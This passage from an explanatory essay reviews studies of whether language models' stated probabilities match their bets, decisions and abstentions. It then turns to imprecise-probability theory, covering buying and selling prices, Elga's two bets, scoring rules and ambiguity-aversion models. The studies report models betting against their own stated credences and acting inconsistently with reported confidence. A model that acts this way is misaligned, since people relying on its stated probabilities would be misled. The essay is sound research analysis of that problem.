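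The other 12 prompts formed four matched sets of three. In one set, a prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. Another said that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. An agent that maximizes expected points should switch at a probability of one third in all three. The other sets had switching points of 20%, 10% and 5%.

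Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1. The stated probability scatters around z, and the chance of choosing to act rises with z, from a level and at a rate that can differ between prompts. The model assumes that the 16 answers are independent of one another given z, so z must account for any correlation among them. The researchers fitted this model on some cases. On new cases, they estimated z from the probability answers to predict the decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the probability answers.

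They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable of the nine language models and much lower for the weakest. For the strongest, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, predictions also remained accurate on a type of decision or a domain that the researchers had left out of the fitting. This accuracy is more persuasive than the fit alone, because a flexible enough fitted model could encode any behaviour in one number.

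For the best models, the stated probability alone recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance above chance. For example, if all the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, then subtracting the chance level of 0.50 from each would give a share of 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The share was much lower for weak models.

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether decisions carried information about the truth beyond what was in z. For highly capable models, they found very little, less than 5% on a relative scale. But this test is easier to pass than the one by Yamin and colleagues, because Smolin and Wilder estimated z using the decision being tested, so the estimate already contained some of the decision's information.

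The hidden number can also belong to a single run of a model rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, and drew five separate probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the estimates for a case. In a further experiment, answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case.

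This affects how to interpret the decisions that seemed to reveal more than the stated probabilities. Suppose a model reaches 40% in one conversation and 20% in another, and both figures contain some real information about the patient. If the report comes from the first conversation and the diagnosis from the second, the diagnosis will add information to the report even though each accurately reflects the reasoning behind it. Some of what Yamin and colleagues measured may therefore be a difference between runs, which they could reduce by asking for the probability and the decision after the same reasoning. But then the model might make its decision fit the number it had just written.

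### Bets that contradict the stated probability

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, reached a much less favourable conclusion. The researchers asked seven models about 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's credence both by asking for a number and by reading the token probabilities of a one-letter answer, T or F. In a separate prompt, they presented the site's probability as a market price and asked the model to bet.

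The model's instructions were to maximize either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money. With $100 and logarithmic utility, a model that assigns a 35% probability to an event priced at 25% should stake $13.30 on "yes". Most models could work out such bets on a fair coin. On the real questions with logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the optimum than if they had never bet or had treated every event as 50% likely.

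At most 79% of any model's bets went in the direction its measured credence implied, and the GPT models bet in the opposite direction more often than not. Yet each model tended to choose the same sides under both utility functions, so the bets weren't random.

Learning from the market price can reverse a model's bet only if the model overshoots the price. A model that moves from 35% to 30% on seeing a price of 25% should bet less, but it should still bet on "yes". A more plausible explanation for the reversed bets is that the model may have bet on a new estimate, since the betting prompt included an instruction to form its own. When the old estimate was close to the price, a small change would be enough to switch sides. Even this would not explain why the GPT models were on the wrong side most of the time.

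The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). Newer models seem to do better. Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of z at which each model switched from declining an action to taking it, and compared it with the value the prompt implied. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the implied value in all three framings. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the framing, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

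None of the seven models that Pal and colleagues tested was among these nine, and the tasks also differed. In the newer study, the model only had to accept or decline a bet with stated payoffs, without comparing its estimate with a market price or calculating a stake. The difference in tasks might explain some of the difference between the studies, but not the trend within the newer one, because all nine models answered the same prompts. But GPT-5.6 Terra might also bet against its stated probabilities if it had to trade against a market.

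### Confidence in an answer and the choice to withhold it

For a model that answers questions, the most relevant event is often "my answer is correct", and the model's credence in this event should affect whether it answers at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured each model's confidence in two ways before mentioning that it could abstain. The first measure was the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on other questions. For the second, verbal measure, they showed the model its answer and asked it to place its confidence in one of ten ranges.

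When given a fifth option for abstaining, GPT-4o took it on 56.6% of the questions. Token-based confidence predicted these choices far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. An extra ten percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

To test whether confidence causes these choices, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions for which the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and 25 for which the gap was small. They averaged the model's internal activity over each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then added or subtracted the resulting pattern while the model worked on 500 different questions. The model normally abstained on 28.2% of these. At the strongest setting,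 adding the pattern in the middle layers reduced the abstention rate to 7.0%, and subtracting the pattern raised the rate to 66.5%.

A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between abstaining and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence drives abstention. The experiment shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but this may not be the model's confidence that its answer is correct. They built the pattern from the gap between answering and abstaining, so it could equally represent a readiness to answer. The 67% figure doesn't settle this, because Gemma always gave its most probable option, so a shift of probability towards abstaining is almost the same thing as the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

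In the last part of the study, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. Both the threshold and the model's earlier confidence had large effects on whether it answered. But when GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining at 80%. As with the weaker models that Smolin and Wilder tested, both numbers affected GPT-4o's choices, but it didn't compare them on the same scale.

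Verbal confidence was worse than token-based confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, but adding it to token-based confidence improved predictions of abstention in all four models. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4). Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model's internal confidence has two partly separate components, one tied to producing the answer and one to evaluating it.

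A single credence could produce the same result if both measures were noisy. Similarly, two inaccurate thermometers predict how many people will wear coats better than one does, even if one is worse than the other and both measure the same temperature. The two explanations have different implications for the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities do not account for. If this part is another noisy reading of the same credence, it should help to predict both whether the answer is correct and whether the model abstains. If it reflects something else, such as a readiness to commit to an answer, it may predict abstention but be little help in predicting correctness.

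How researchers measure confidence can reverse the result. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded how often they kept them. A consistent model should keep its more confident answers more often. On a score from −1 to 1, where 1 means that this happened without exception, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions, the same behaviour under challenge gave a score of −0.89 when they measured confidence by token probabilities, but 0.64 when they measured it by how often repeated answers agreed.

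In another experiment, the models could use a search tool that they were told was reliable, but only if they were unsure of the answer. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low. Pal and colleagues again found that the models did not always act on their measured confidence. Good calibration did not guarantee consistency. Verbal probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities, with an average calibration error of 0.13 against 0.43, but they were less consistent with the models' actions.

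### Credences in related events

A model could have one credence in each event and still have credences that are inconsistent with each other. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested for this inconsistency, mainly on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions and asked the model how likely each answer was to be correct. Only one answer to a question can be right, so the probabilities of the different answers should add up to no more than 1. On average, the total exceeded this limit by about 5, because the model was nearly certain of several different answers to the same question. If it were willing to bet at these probabilities, it would pay about $6 for a set of bets that could return at most $1.

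They also used questions with two steps, such as "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" Anyone who can answer this should be able to answer "Where was Steven Spielberg born?", so confidence in the answer to the longer question should never be higher. The model's stated probabilities broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, mainly because they were close to 100% for both versions. When the researchers instead measured confidence by the share of the 16 sampled answers that agreed, the model broke the rule 31% of the time.

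Matta and colleagues recognize that this could mean either that the model's credences are incoherent or that agreement between samples does not measure them. Chance could also produce some of the differences. If the true rate of agreement is 70%, an estimate from 16 samples will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so two equally easy questions will often appear to differ. The 31% figure is therefore weak evidence about the model's credences.

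Another version of this work, *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, calls its set of tests CoherenceBench. It also trains a model with a penalty whenever a bettor could exploit the model's probabilities for a sure gain. This made the probabilities more coherent than training on the Brier score did, including on new kinds of questions. But a model can learn to state coherent numbers without acting on them, so the tests that compare reports with decisions would still be necessary.

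Other studies found similar problems. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease, then for the probability of the disease given each possible value of some further fact about the patient, and for the probability of each value. The overall probability should equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probability of each value. The models' answers were often far from that average, and the models whose decisions best matched their reported probabilities were not necessarily the most consistent on this test.

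Pal and colleagues showed models part of a patient's record and then the rest. They compared the change in each model's probability of diabetes with the change that Bayes' theorem required, given the model's own estimates of how likely the new facts were. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In six of the seven models, the probability predicted the diagnosis less well after the full record than after the partial one. The models had to reply with a single letter, though, so these results may reveal little about how they update when they can reason first.

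These failures matter for second-order uncertainty because most ways of identifying it compare credences in related events. The model with the flat curve Beta(1, 1) should give two heads in a row a probability of one third, and the model with Beta(50, 50) slightly more than one quarter. If a model's credences in single and repeated tosses are inconsistent, no curve will match them all, and a curve fitted to them anyway may not describe anything in the model.

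### The missing second dimension

Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, for all nine language models in all three domains. The predictions hardly changed. This might suggest that the models have a credence in each event but no separate state that represents how settled that credence is.

A second-order distribution could be present in every case without the second number explaining any of the behaviour. All 16 prompts about a case concern the same single event, and an expected-utility agent's bets and decisions about one event depend only on the mean of its second-order distribution. Asking for the probability in three different ways doesn't help, because the answer to each is that same mean.

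One of the Werewolf prompts illustrates this. The model sees the game from the position of Alex, who knows that two of the six other surviving players are werewolves. One player has spoken, but Jamie has not. A reasonable credence that Jamie is a werewolf is one third, and the discussion to come could change it a great deal. In another game, the model might also have a credence of one third that a player is a werewolf, but only after hearing the accusations and after everyone has finished speaking. That credence is settled relative to what the players may still say, unlike the credence about Jamie. An expected-utility agent should still answer each of the 16 prompts the same way in both games. The prompts don't include a question about what the model would think if another player accused Jamie, or about whether hearing more before voting would be worthwhile.

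The result does provide some evidence against another kind of agent, one that dislikes acting on unsettled probabilities. Suppose an agent's probability interval for kidney disease runs from 0.25 to 0.45, it states the midpoint, 0.35, and it judges each option by the worst expected result within the interval. It will decline a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, because at a probability of 0.25 the bet loses a quarter of a point on average. But if missing a case loses two points and an unnecessary test loses one, it will screen the patient, because the worst expected loss is 0.75 for screening and 0.90 for not screening. An agent with a single probability of 0.35 would both take the bet and screen.

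For agents like this, wider intervals would make bets rarer and screening more common at the same stated probability. The second number could have captured this pattern, because Smolin and Wilder let it raise the chance of one action and lower the chance of another. Their null result is evidence against the pattern, provided that some cases had much wider intervals than others with similar credences. This may not have been true of the kidney patients, whose profiles all had the same format. If the intervals were about equally wide in every case, their effect would have appeared in the fitted switching points instead, raising them for bets and lowering them for screening.

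Weaker models often had higher switching points for bets. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this, and a dislike of unsettled probabilities could too. In the strongest model, the switching points hardly depended on the framing, so neither attitude is likely to have had much effect. This is evidence about how the model acts on its credence, but it doesn't show how settled that credence is.

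Another limitation of the statistical model was that the second number could make an action more or less likely, but could not make the stated probabilities more scattered in some cases than in others. If a language model gave steady answers about familiar matters and erratic ones about unfamiliar matters, this version would not have captured the difference.

A second dimension would not have been enough to show second-order uncertainty, either. It might have reflected a general caution about acting, or the readiness to commit that could explain the abstention results. To tell these apart, researchers could vary the amount of evidence behind the same stated probability and add questions whose answers should depend on that evidence. With the two coins, for example, they could ask for the probability of heads on the second toss if the first lands heads. The answer should be 67% for the model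 with the flat curve and about 50.5% for the model with the narrow one.

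## Buying and selling prices under imprecise probabilities

De Finetti's method makes an agent name one price at which it will either buy or sell a ticket. An agent with an unsettled probability may have no such price. It might pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if a coin lands heads, sell one for no less than 60 cents, and refuse to trade at any price in between. If only unsettled probabilities produced such gaps, an observer could measure second-order uncertainty from the two prices.

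### One price to buy and another to sell

In 1961, C.A.B. Smith questioned de Finetti's assumption that an agent unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. In 1991, Peter Walley built a theory of statistical inference without this assumption. In Walley's theory, an agent's lower probability for an event is the highest price at which it will buy a $1 ticket on the event, and its upper probability is the lowest price at which it will sell one. For the agent above, these are 0.40 and 0.60. The agent gains 60 cents on tails and loses 40 cents on heads whether it sells a heads ticket for 60 cents or buys a tails ticket for 40 cents. The upper probability of heads is therefore one minus the lower probability of tails, so an agent's buying prices determine its selling prices.

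The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives the conditions under which such prices are coherent. The agent must accept every bet that is certain to win and refuse every bet that is certain to lose. It must also accept the sum of any two bets it accepts, and any positive multiple of a bet it accepts. Buying prices meet these conditions if and only if they are the lowest expected values given by some set of probability functions.

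This resembles de Finetti's theorem, but de Finetti's prices determine a single probability function, whereas several credal sets can produce the same buying and selling prices. One agent may treat only 0.4 and 0.6 as possible probabilities of heads, while another also includes every value in between. Both will name the same prices for every bet on one toss, because a bet's expected value is linear in the probability, so its lowest and highest values occur at the ends of the interval.

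The lack of a gap between buying and selling prices is also weak evidence of confidence. If the model that knows nothing about its coin has an interval from 0 to 1, it will pay nothing for a heads ticket and sell one only for the full dollar. But if it has the flat curve Beta(1, 1) and maximizes expected utility, it will have no gap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute about whether separate buying and selling prices are better evidence of an agent's credences than a single price. Jon Williamson argues that a single price reveals something about those credences, whereas an agent that is allowed to refuse bets may refuse all but the extremely favourable ones, which reveals nothing. Mark Kaplan objects that a person forced to name a single price may say 0.8 without having any reason to choose that number. Both criticisms are correct, because a forced number can conceal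 an interval of credences, and an agent may refuse bets for reasons other than having such an interval.

### Other causes of a gap

Walley's interpretation assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it values every extra dollar equally. Without this assumption, an agent with a credence of exactly one half can show the same gap between its buying and selling prices. If it has $100 and logarithmic utility, it will pay at most $33.33 for a ticket that returns $83.33 on heads, and will sell such a ticket for no less than $50. These prices are 40% and 60% of the prize. But for a $1 ticket, its prices are about 49.9 and 50.1 cents, so the observer can nearly eliminate this kind of gap by keeping the stakes small.

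Small stakes don't help if the agent dislikes losses as such. An agent that weighs each dollar lost 1.5 times as heavily as a dollar won will buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 cents per dollar of prize, however small the stakes. The observer can check for this with a coin the agent knows to be fair. Dislike of risk or losses will produce a gap for that coin too, so only the additional gap for the unfamiliar coin could be due to an unsettled probability.

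Suspicion of the other trader is harder to rule out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) argue that people avoid bets with unknown chances because anyone who offers such a bet may have an advantage. Suppose an agent has a credence of one half in heads but thinks the other trader has a 20% chance of knowing how the coin will land. A trader who knows will sell heads tickets only if the coin will land tails, and buy them only if it will land heads. A trader who doesn't know is equally likely to buy or sell. By Bayes' theorem, the agent's credence in heads should be 0.40 if the trader wants to sell and 0.60 if the trader wants to buy.

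This agent has one credence at a time, not an interval, yet its prices match the first agent's. It may have no such suspicion about a coin it knows to be fair, in which case comparing the coins won't reveal the problem. The observer could use a random draw to set the price and to determine whether the agent buys or sells, but this works only if the agent believes the draw is random.

A language model may also decline bets out of a trained habit. If it has learned to avoid gambling, it may turn down bets at any price, but it should then do so for the fair coin as well. If it has learned to react to phrases such as "unknown bias", it could show a gap between buying and selling prices for the unfamiliar coin alone, even without holding a range of probabilities. To test for this, the observer could keep the phrase in the prompt and add a record of a thousand tosses. The gap should shrink if it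 reflects the model's evidence about the coin, but not if it is a reaction to the phrase.

### The sweetening test

An agent that won't trade a ticket for 50 cents may consider the two equally good, or it may be unable to rank them. One behaviourist argument is that choices can't distinguish these states, because an agent that has to choose will always pick something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that agents in the two states respond differently to a small bonus. If the agent is indifferent, adding one cent to either option will determine its choice. If it finds the options incomparable, it may find the ticket and 51 cents incomparable too. For an agent with a probability interval from 0.40 to 0.60, the cash is clearly better only above 60 cents and clearly worse only below 40 cents.

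This test needs two choices from the same agent. An agent that takes the ticket over 51 cents may prefer the ticket, so the observer also has to see it take 49 cents over the ticket. An agent that prefers more money to less can't make both choices if it has a fixed ranking of the options.

But a language model might do both because its choices are partly random. The observer would therefore need to run the test many times and compare the results with those for a ticket on the fair coin. Suppose that raising the cash offer from 49 to 51 cents increases the share of runs in which the model takes the cash from 5% to 95% for the fair coin, but only from 48% to 52% for the unfamiliar coin. If the same amount of randomness affects the model's choices in both cases, randomness alone does not explain the difference.

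A credence that changes between runs could explain it, though. If the model arrives at 0.43 in one run and 0.57 in another, two cents will rarely affect its choice. This is a realistic concern, given how much the estimates in Smolin and Wilder's study depended on the reasoning in each run. To keep the reasoning the same, the observer could have the model reason about the coin once, then start several separate continuations from that point, each with a different amount of cash. The model would not see its other choices. The observer would also have to vary the order of the options in case the model favours the first.

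A bonus can also show whether an agent really prefers known chances. An agent might consider tickets on the two coins equally good and choose the familiar coin only to break the tie. Using an example with draws from an urn, Bradley (2019) points out in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that such an agent should switch as soon as the less familiar option pays slightly more. An agent that really prefers known chances should still choose the familiar option when the bonus is that small.

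### How the same interval leads to different choices

The choices of an agent with an interval depend on its decision rule. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* compares several rules. Maximin picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. E-admissibility, the central part of the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, permits an option if at least one probability function in the agent's set ranks no alternative above it. Maximality permits an option unless every function in the set ranks the same alternative above it.

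Suppose an agent with an interval from 0.40 to 0.60 for heads can choose a $1 ticket on heads, a $1 ticket on tails, or 45 cents in cash. The table shows what each rule permits, along with the choices of an agent that has a single credence of 0.5 and maximizes expected value.

| Rule | Heads ticket | Tails ticket | 45 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No | No | Yes |
| E-admissibility | Yes | Yes | No |
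| Maximality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single credence of 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent that follows maximin must take the cash, because either ticket could be worth as little as 40 cents. An agent that follows Levi's rule, E-admissibility, must refuse it, because one of the tickets is worth at least 50 cents whatever the probability of heads. The two agents therefore make opposite choices with the same probability interval, and the choice made under Levi's rule doesn't distinguish that agent here from one with a settled credence.

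Offering 55 cents in cash would be more revealing. The agent with a single credence must take the cash, while E-admissibility permits all three options if the other agent's credal set contains every value from 0.4 to 0.6. The choice can also separate that set from one containing only 0.4 and 0.6, although both produce the same prices. Under either of those two values, one ticket or the other is worth 60 cents, so E-admissibility forbids the cash for the smaller set. It permits the cash for the full interval because the cash is the best option at 0.5.

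The decision rule also affects the sweetening test. Maximin gives each option one value, so a maximin agent choosing between a heads ticket and cash will switch at exactly 40 cents. At that point, it will respond to a one-cent bonus as readily as an agent with a precise credence. An observer who took it for an expected-utility agent would infer a credence of 0.40 in heads and, from the tails ticket, 0.40 in tails. The observer could detect the mistake only by noticing that the two credences sum to 0.80 instead of 1.

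### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argued that a perfectly rational agent can't have an interval at all. Let H be any proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The agent receives two offers, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

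The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and does not change its opinion of H between the offers. It gains $5 whatever happens if it takes both bets, and nothing if it refuses both. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will therefore take at least one of the bets.

An agent with a single credence p always accepts at least one of the two bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which is negative only if p is above 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which is negative only if p is below 0.4. No value of p makes both negative. But suppose the agent's credence is an interval from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. It seems natural to say that the agent may refuse either bet, and so may refuse both in turn.

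Elga considers several ways defenders of intervals could avoid this result. One is to evaluate every bet at the midpoint of the interval. An agent with an interval from 0.1 to 0.8 would then value a $100 ticket at exactly $45, which Elga thinks defeats the purpose of having an interval. Another is to say that refusing bet A narrows the interval to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent will accept bet B. But then choosing to wear a rain poncho could make someone confident that it will rain, even though they have learned nothing about the weather.

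A defender could instead require the agent to plan to take B if it refuses A, or call refusing both bets irrational even if each refusal is rational on its own. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers bet B, her beliefs and the possible payoffs are the same whether she has just refused bet A or was never offered it. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in the first case and allow her to refuse it in the second.

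Chandler replies that the argument relies on evaluating each bet as if the other did not exist, which a maximin agent that looks ahead will not do. With the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, if the agent has taken A, it will also take B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has an expected value as low as −$5. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B. Its first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so it takes A and then B. Chandler proves that a maximin agent will take at least one bet whatever its interval, provided it is sure that it will remember its first choice, keep its opinion of H and choose rationally the second time.

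In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that the argument does not defeat this rule, though an agent who follows it must sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

Chandler's defence does not extend to Levi's rule, E-admissibility. Suppose an agent's set contains one function that gives H probability 1 and another that gives it probability 0, and both give a 50% chance that the agent will take B, whether or not it takes A. Under the first function, taking A has an expected value of −$2.50 and refusing it has one of $7.50, so E-admissibility permits the agent to refuse A. Under the second, B is sure to lose, so the agent may refuse B too. Elga notes that Levi recognized and accepted this consequence.

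Bradley and Steele (2014) defend rules that permit both refusals. They argue that an agent should make the best decision it can at the time, and that comparing whole sequences afterwards doesn't help it decide. Chandler similarly observes that the agent never gets to choose directly between taking both bets and taking neither. These points seem less persuasive when the agent knows about both offers from the start, because it can foresee that two refusals will cost it $5.

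Refusing both bets, the pattern Elga calls irrational, is useful to an observer because no single credence can produce it under his assumptions. Telling the agent about both bets in advance also rules out two other explanations, risk aversion and fear of a better-informed trader. A risk-averse agent that looks ahead will prefer a certain $5 to nothing, and a better-informed trader can't profit from an agent that takes both bets. If a model refused both bets on the unfamiliar coin but took at least one on the fair coin, a general habit of declining would not explain the difference. The model might still have judged each bet separately and refused out of suspicion.

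If the model takes both bets, the observer learns much less. A model with a credence of 0.5 will take both, but so will a maximin agent that looks ahead, even if its interval runs from 0 to 1. The maximin agent would refuse bet A if it were offered without any mention of bet B, but risk aversion or suspicion could also explain that refusal.

Both offers also have to come in the same conversation. A model with a credence of 0.7 in one conversation and 0.3 in another would refuse A in the first and B in the second without having an interval in either. Bradley describes a decision theory, proposed by Sarah Moss, in which an agent with an interval identifies with one probability function in its set, acts on it, and only rarely switches to another. Such an agent could behave exactly like one with a single credence within a conversation, and could look like one whose credence varies when several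 conversations are compared.

### Scoring interval forecasts

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number is strictly proper for interval forecasts, so an observer cannot avoid these problems by asking for the interval and using such a rule to reward an honest answer. The earlier proof that no score can reward honest reports of second-order distributions does not cover this case, because it relied on the agent having a single expected penalty, which an agent with a credal set lacks.

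The Brier score illustrates the difficulty. A report of 50% incurs a penalty of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. Suppose a report of "40% to 60%" also incurs 0.25 if the coin lands heads. If its penalty on tails is 0.25 or more, a report of 50% does at least as well in every case, so an agent with that interval has no incentive to report it. If its penalty on tails is lower, say 0.20, an agent with a credence of exactly 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.225 for reporting the interval and 0.25 for reporting 50%, so it will misreport its precise credence as an interval. Changing the interval's penalty on heads to any other value between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because some single-number report has the same penalty on heads, and the same argument applies with that report in place of 50%.

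Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring imprecise credences* responds by rejecting the principle that a rational agent must rate its own belief state as strictly more accurate than every alternative. It characterizes the measures of inaccuracy that satisfy a milder condition. This condition may be reasonable in a theory of accuracy, but it is less useful for eliciting beliefs, because the score gives an agent no reason to be honest if, given its beliefs, it rates another report as highly as the honest one.

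The philosopher Jason Konek proposes scoring an agent's judgements about which bets are worth taking. The penalty averages two kinds of error, roughly endorsing bets that turn out badly and failing to endorse bets that turn out well. Konek aims to show that for every coherent set of judgements, some rule of this type makes that set an admissible choice. The right rule may therefore depend on the agent's beliefs. If so, an observer would need to know something about the interval before choosing a rule to elicit it.

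*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the forecaster's indecision, since different reports can be best under different probability functions in a credal set. It argues that forecasters can't resolve this indecision on their own without discarding their uncertainty, and that whoever will use the forecast must share their preferences with the forecaster.

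Asking for a single probability instead can hide the interval, in ways that depend on the forecaster's decision rule. Lecture slides by Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), in *SIPTA Summer School*, compare the forecasts that different rules recommend under a strictly proper score. E-admissibility permits any probability in the interval. The minimax rule, which is maximin applied to penalties, picks the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected penalty. Under the Brier score, this is the number in the interval closest to 50%. A minimax forecaster would therefore say 50% for both of our coins, and 60% for an event with an interval from 60% to 90%.

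## Separating perceived ambiguity from attitude to ambiguity

An agent that dislikes betting on unknown odds will treat the familiar and unfamiliar coins differently even in bets on a single toss, so its choices will show its second-order uncertainty. But these choices combine the effects of its perceived ambiguity (how unsettled its probability of heads is) and its ambiguity attitude (how much it minds betting on an unsettled probability).

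### Ellsberg's urns

The classic evidence that people have such an attitude comes from thought experiments that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in an unknown proportion, and somebody draws one ball. Most people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is blue. Most would also rather win $100 if it is blue or green than if it is red or green.

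No single probability function fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse, because green wins either way. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts should not depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. Changing the common payment on green from nothing to $100 reverses the preference. In both choices, people take the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one third for red and two thirds for blue or green.

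The two coins allow a simpler version. An agent might prefer the familiar coin when betting on heads because it thinks the unfamiliar one favours tails. If it also prefers the familiar coin when betting on tails, no credence explains both preferences, because heads and tails on the unfamiliar coin would each need a probability below one half.

### Three models of ambiguity-averse choice

Economists have proposed several formulas for agents like this. As before, let a bet give utility a on heads and b on tails, so that its expected utility is pa + (1 − p)b when the coin's bias is p.

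Maxmin expected utility is the maximin rule with utilities in place of dollars, where p ranges over the agent's probability interval:

V = min [pa + (1 − p)b].

Alpha-maxmin adds a weight α between 0 and 1 on the worst case and gives the remaining weight to the best case:

V = α min [pa + (1 − p)b] + (1 − α) max [pa + (1 − p)b].

When α is 1, this is maxmin. In both formulas, the interval represents perceived ambiguity, and α represents the attitude.

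The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, uses a second-order distribution over the bias θ instead of an interval. It passes the expected utility at each bias through an increasing function φ before taking the average:

V = E[φ(θa + (1 − θ)b)].

If φ is a straight line, this reduces to expected utility. If φ bends downwards, the agent loses more from a bad bias than it gains from a good one of the same size, so it dislikes spread in the distribution. The distribution represents perceived ambiguity, and the curvature of φ represents the agent's attitude to it.

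### Why bets on one event cannot separate them

Under alpha-maxmin, write the interval as m − h to m + h, where m is its midpoint and h is half its width. If a is greater than b, the worst case is at m − h and the best is at m + h. The bet's value is therefore

α[b + (m − h)(a − b)] + (1 − α)[b + (m + h)(a − b)],

which simplifies to ma + (1 − m)b − h(2α − 1)(a − b). If b is greater than a, the worst and best cases change places. Both possibilities fit one formula:

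V = ma + (1 − m)b − h(2α − 1)|a − b|.

The half-width h and the attitude α affect the value of a bet only through the product h(2α − 1). An agent with an interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and α = 0.75 has a product of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. An agent with an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and α = 1 has a product of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The two agents value every bet on the event equally, so they always make the same choices, whatever the prizes. Both have a matching probability of 0.40 for heads and for tails. If both are risk-neutral, they also have the same buying price as each other and the same selling price.

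The two matching probabilities, m − 0.1 and 1 − m − 0.1, are both 0.4. An observer who assumes alpha-maxmin can work out from them that m is 0.5 and that the product of 2α − 1 and the half-width is 0.1. Since 2α − 1 cannot exceed 1, the half-width must be at least 0.1. It could be as large as 0.5, because an agent with an interval from 0 to 1 and α = 0.6 would make the same choices. The interval is therefore only set identified. If α is exactly one half, the product is zero at any width, and the agent behaves as if it had a single credence of m.

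People may be close to that case. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets. Each asset paid off in a different state of the world, and the subjects knew the probability of only one state, which was one third. The best-fitting values of α clustered just above one half. With α = 0.55, even an agent whose interval ran from 0 to 1 would have a matching probability of 0.45, which looks like mild doubt. But the estimated α describes attitude alone only if the subjects thought the other two states could share the remaining two thirds in any proportion. Subjects who considered a narrower range and had a larger α would have made the same choices.

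### The same problem in the smooth model

Suppose that in the smooth model φ(t) = −e^(−λt), where λ measures the dislike of ambiguity, and that the prize has utility 1 and no prize has utility 0. The matching probability of heads is −(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λθ)]. The table gives this probability for four second-order distributions with a mean of 0.5. The triangle is the distribution of the average of two independent draws from the flat curve. The λ = 0 column is for an agent with no dislike of ambiguity, whose φ is a straight line.

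| Second-order distribution | Variance | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.0025 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.495 |
| Triangle | 0.042 | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.419 |
| Beta(1, 1), the flat curve | 0.083 | 0.500 | 0.419 | 0.351 |
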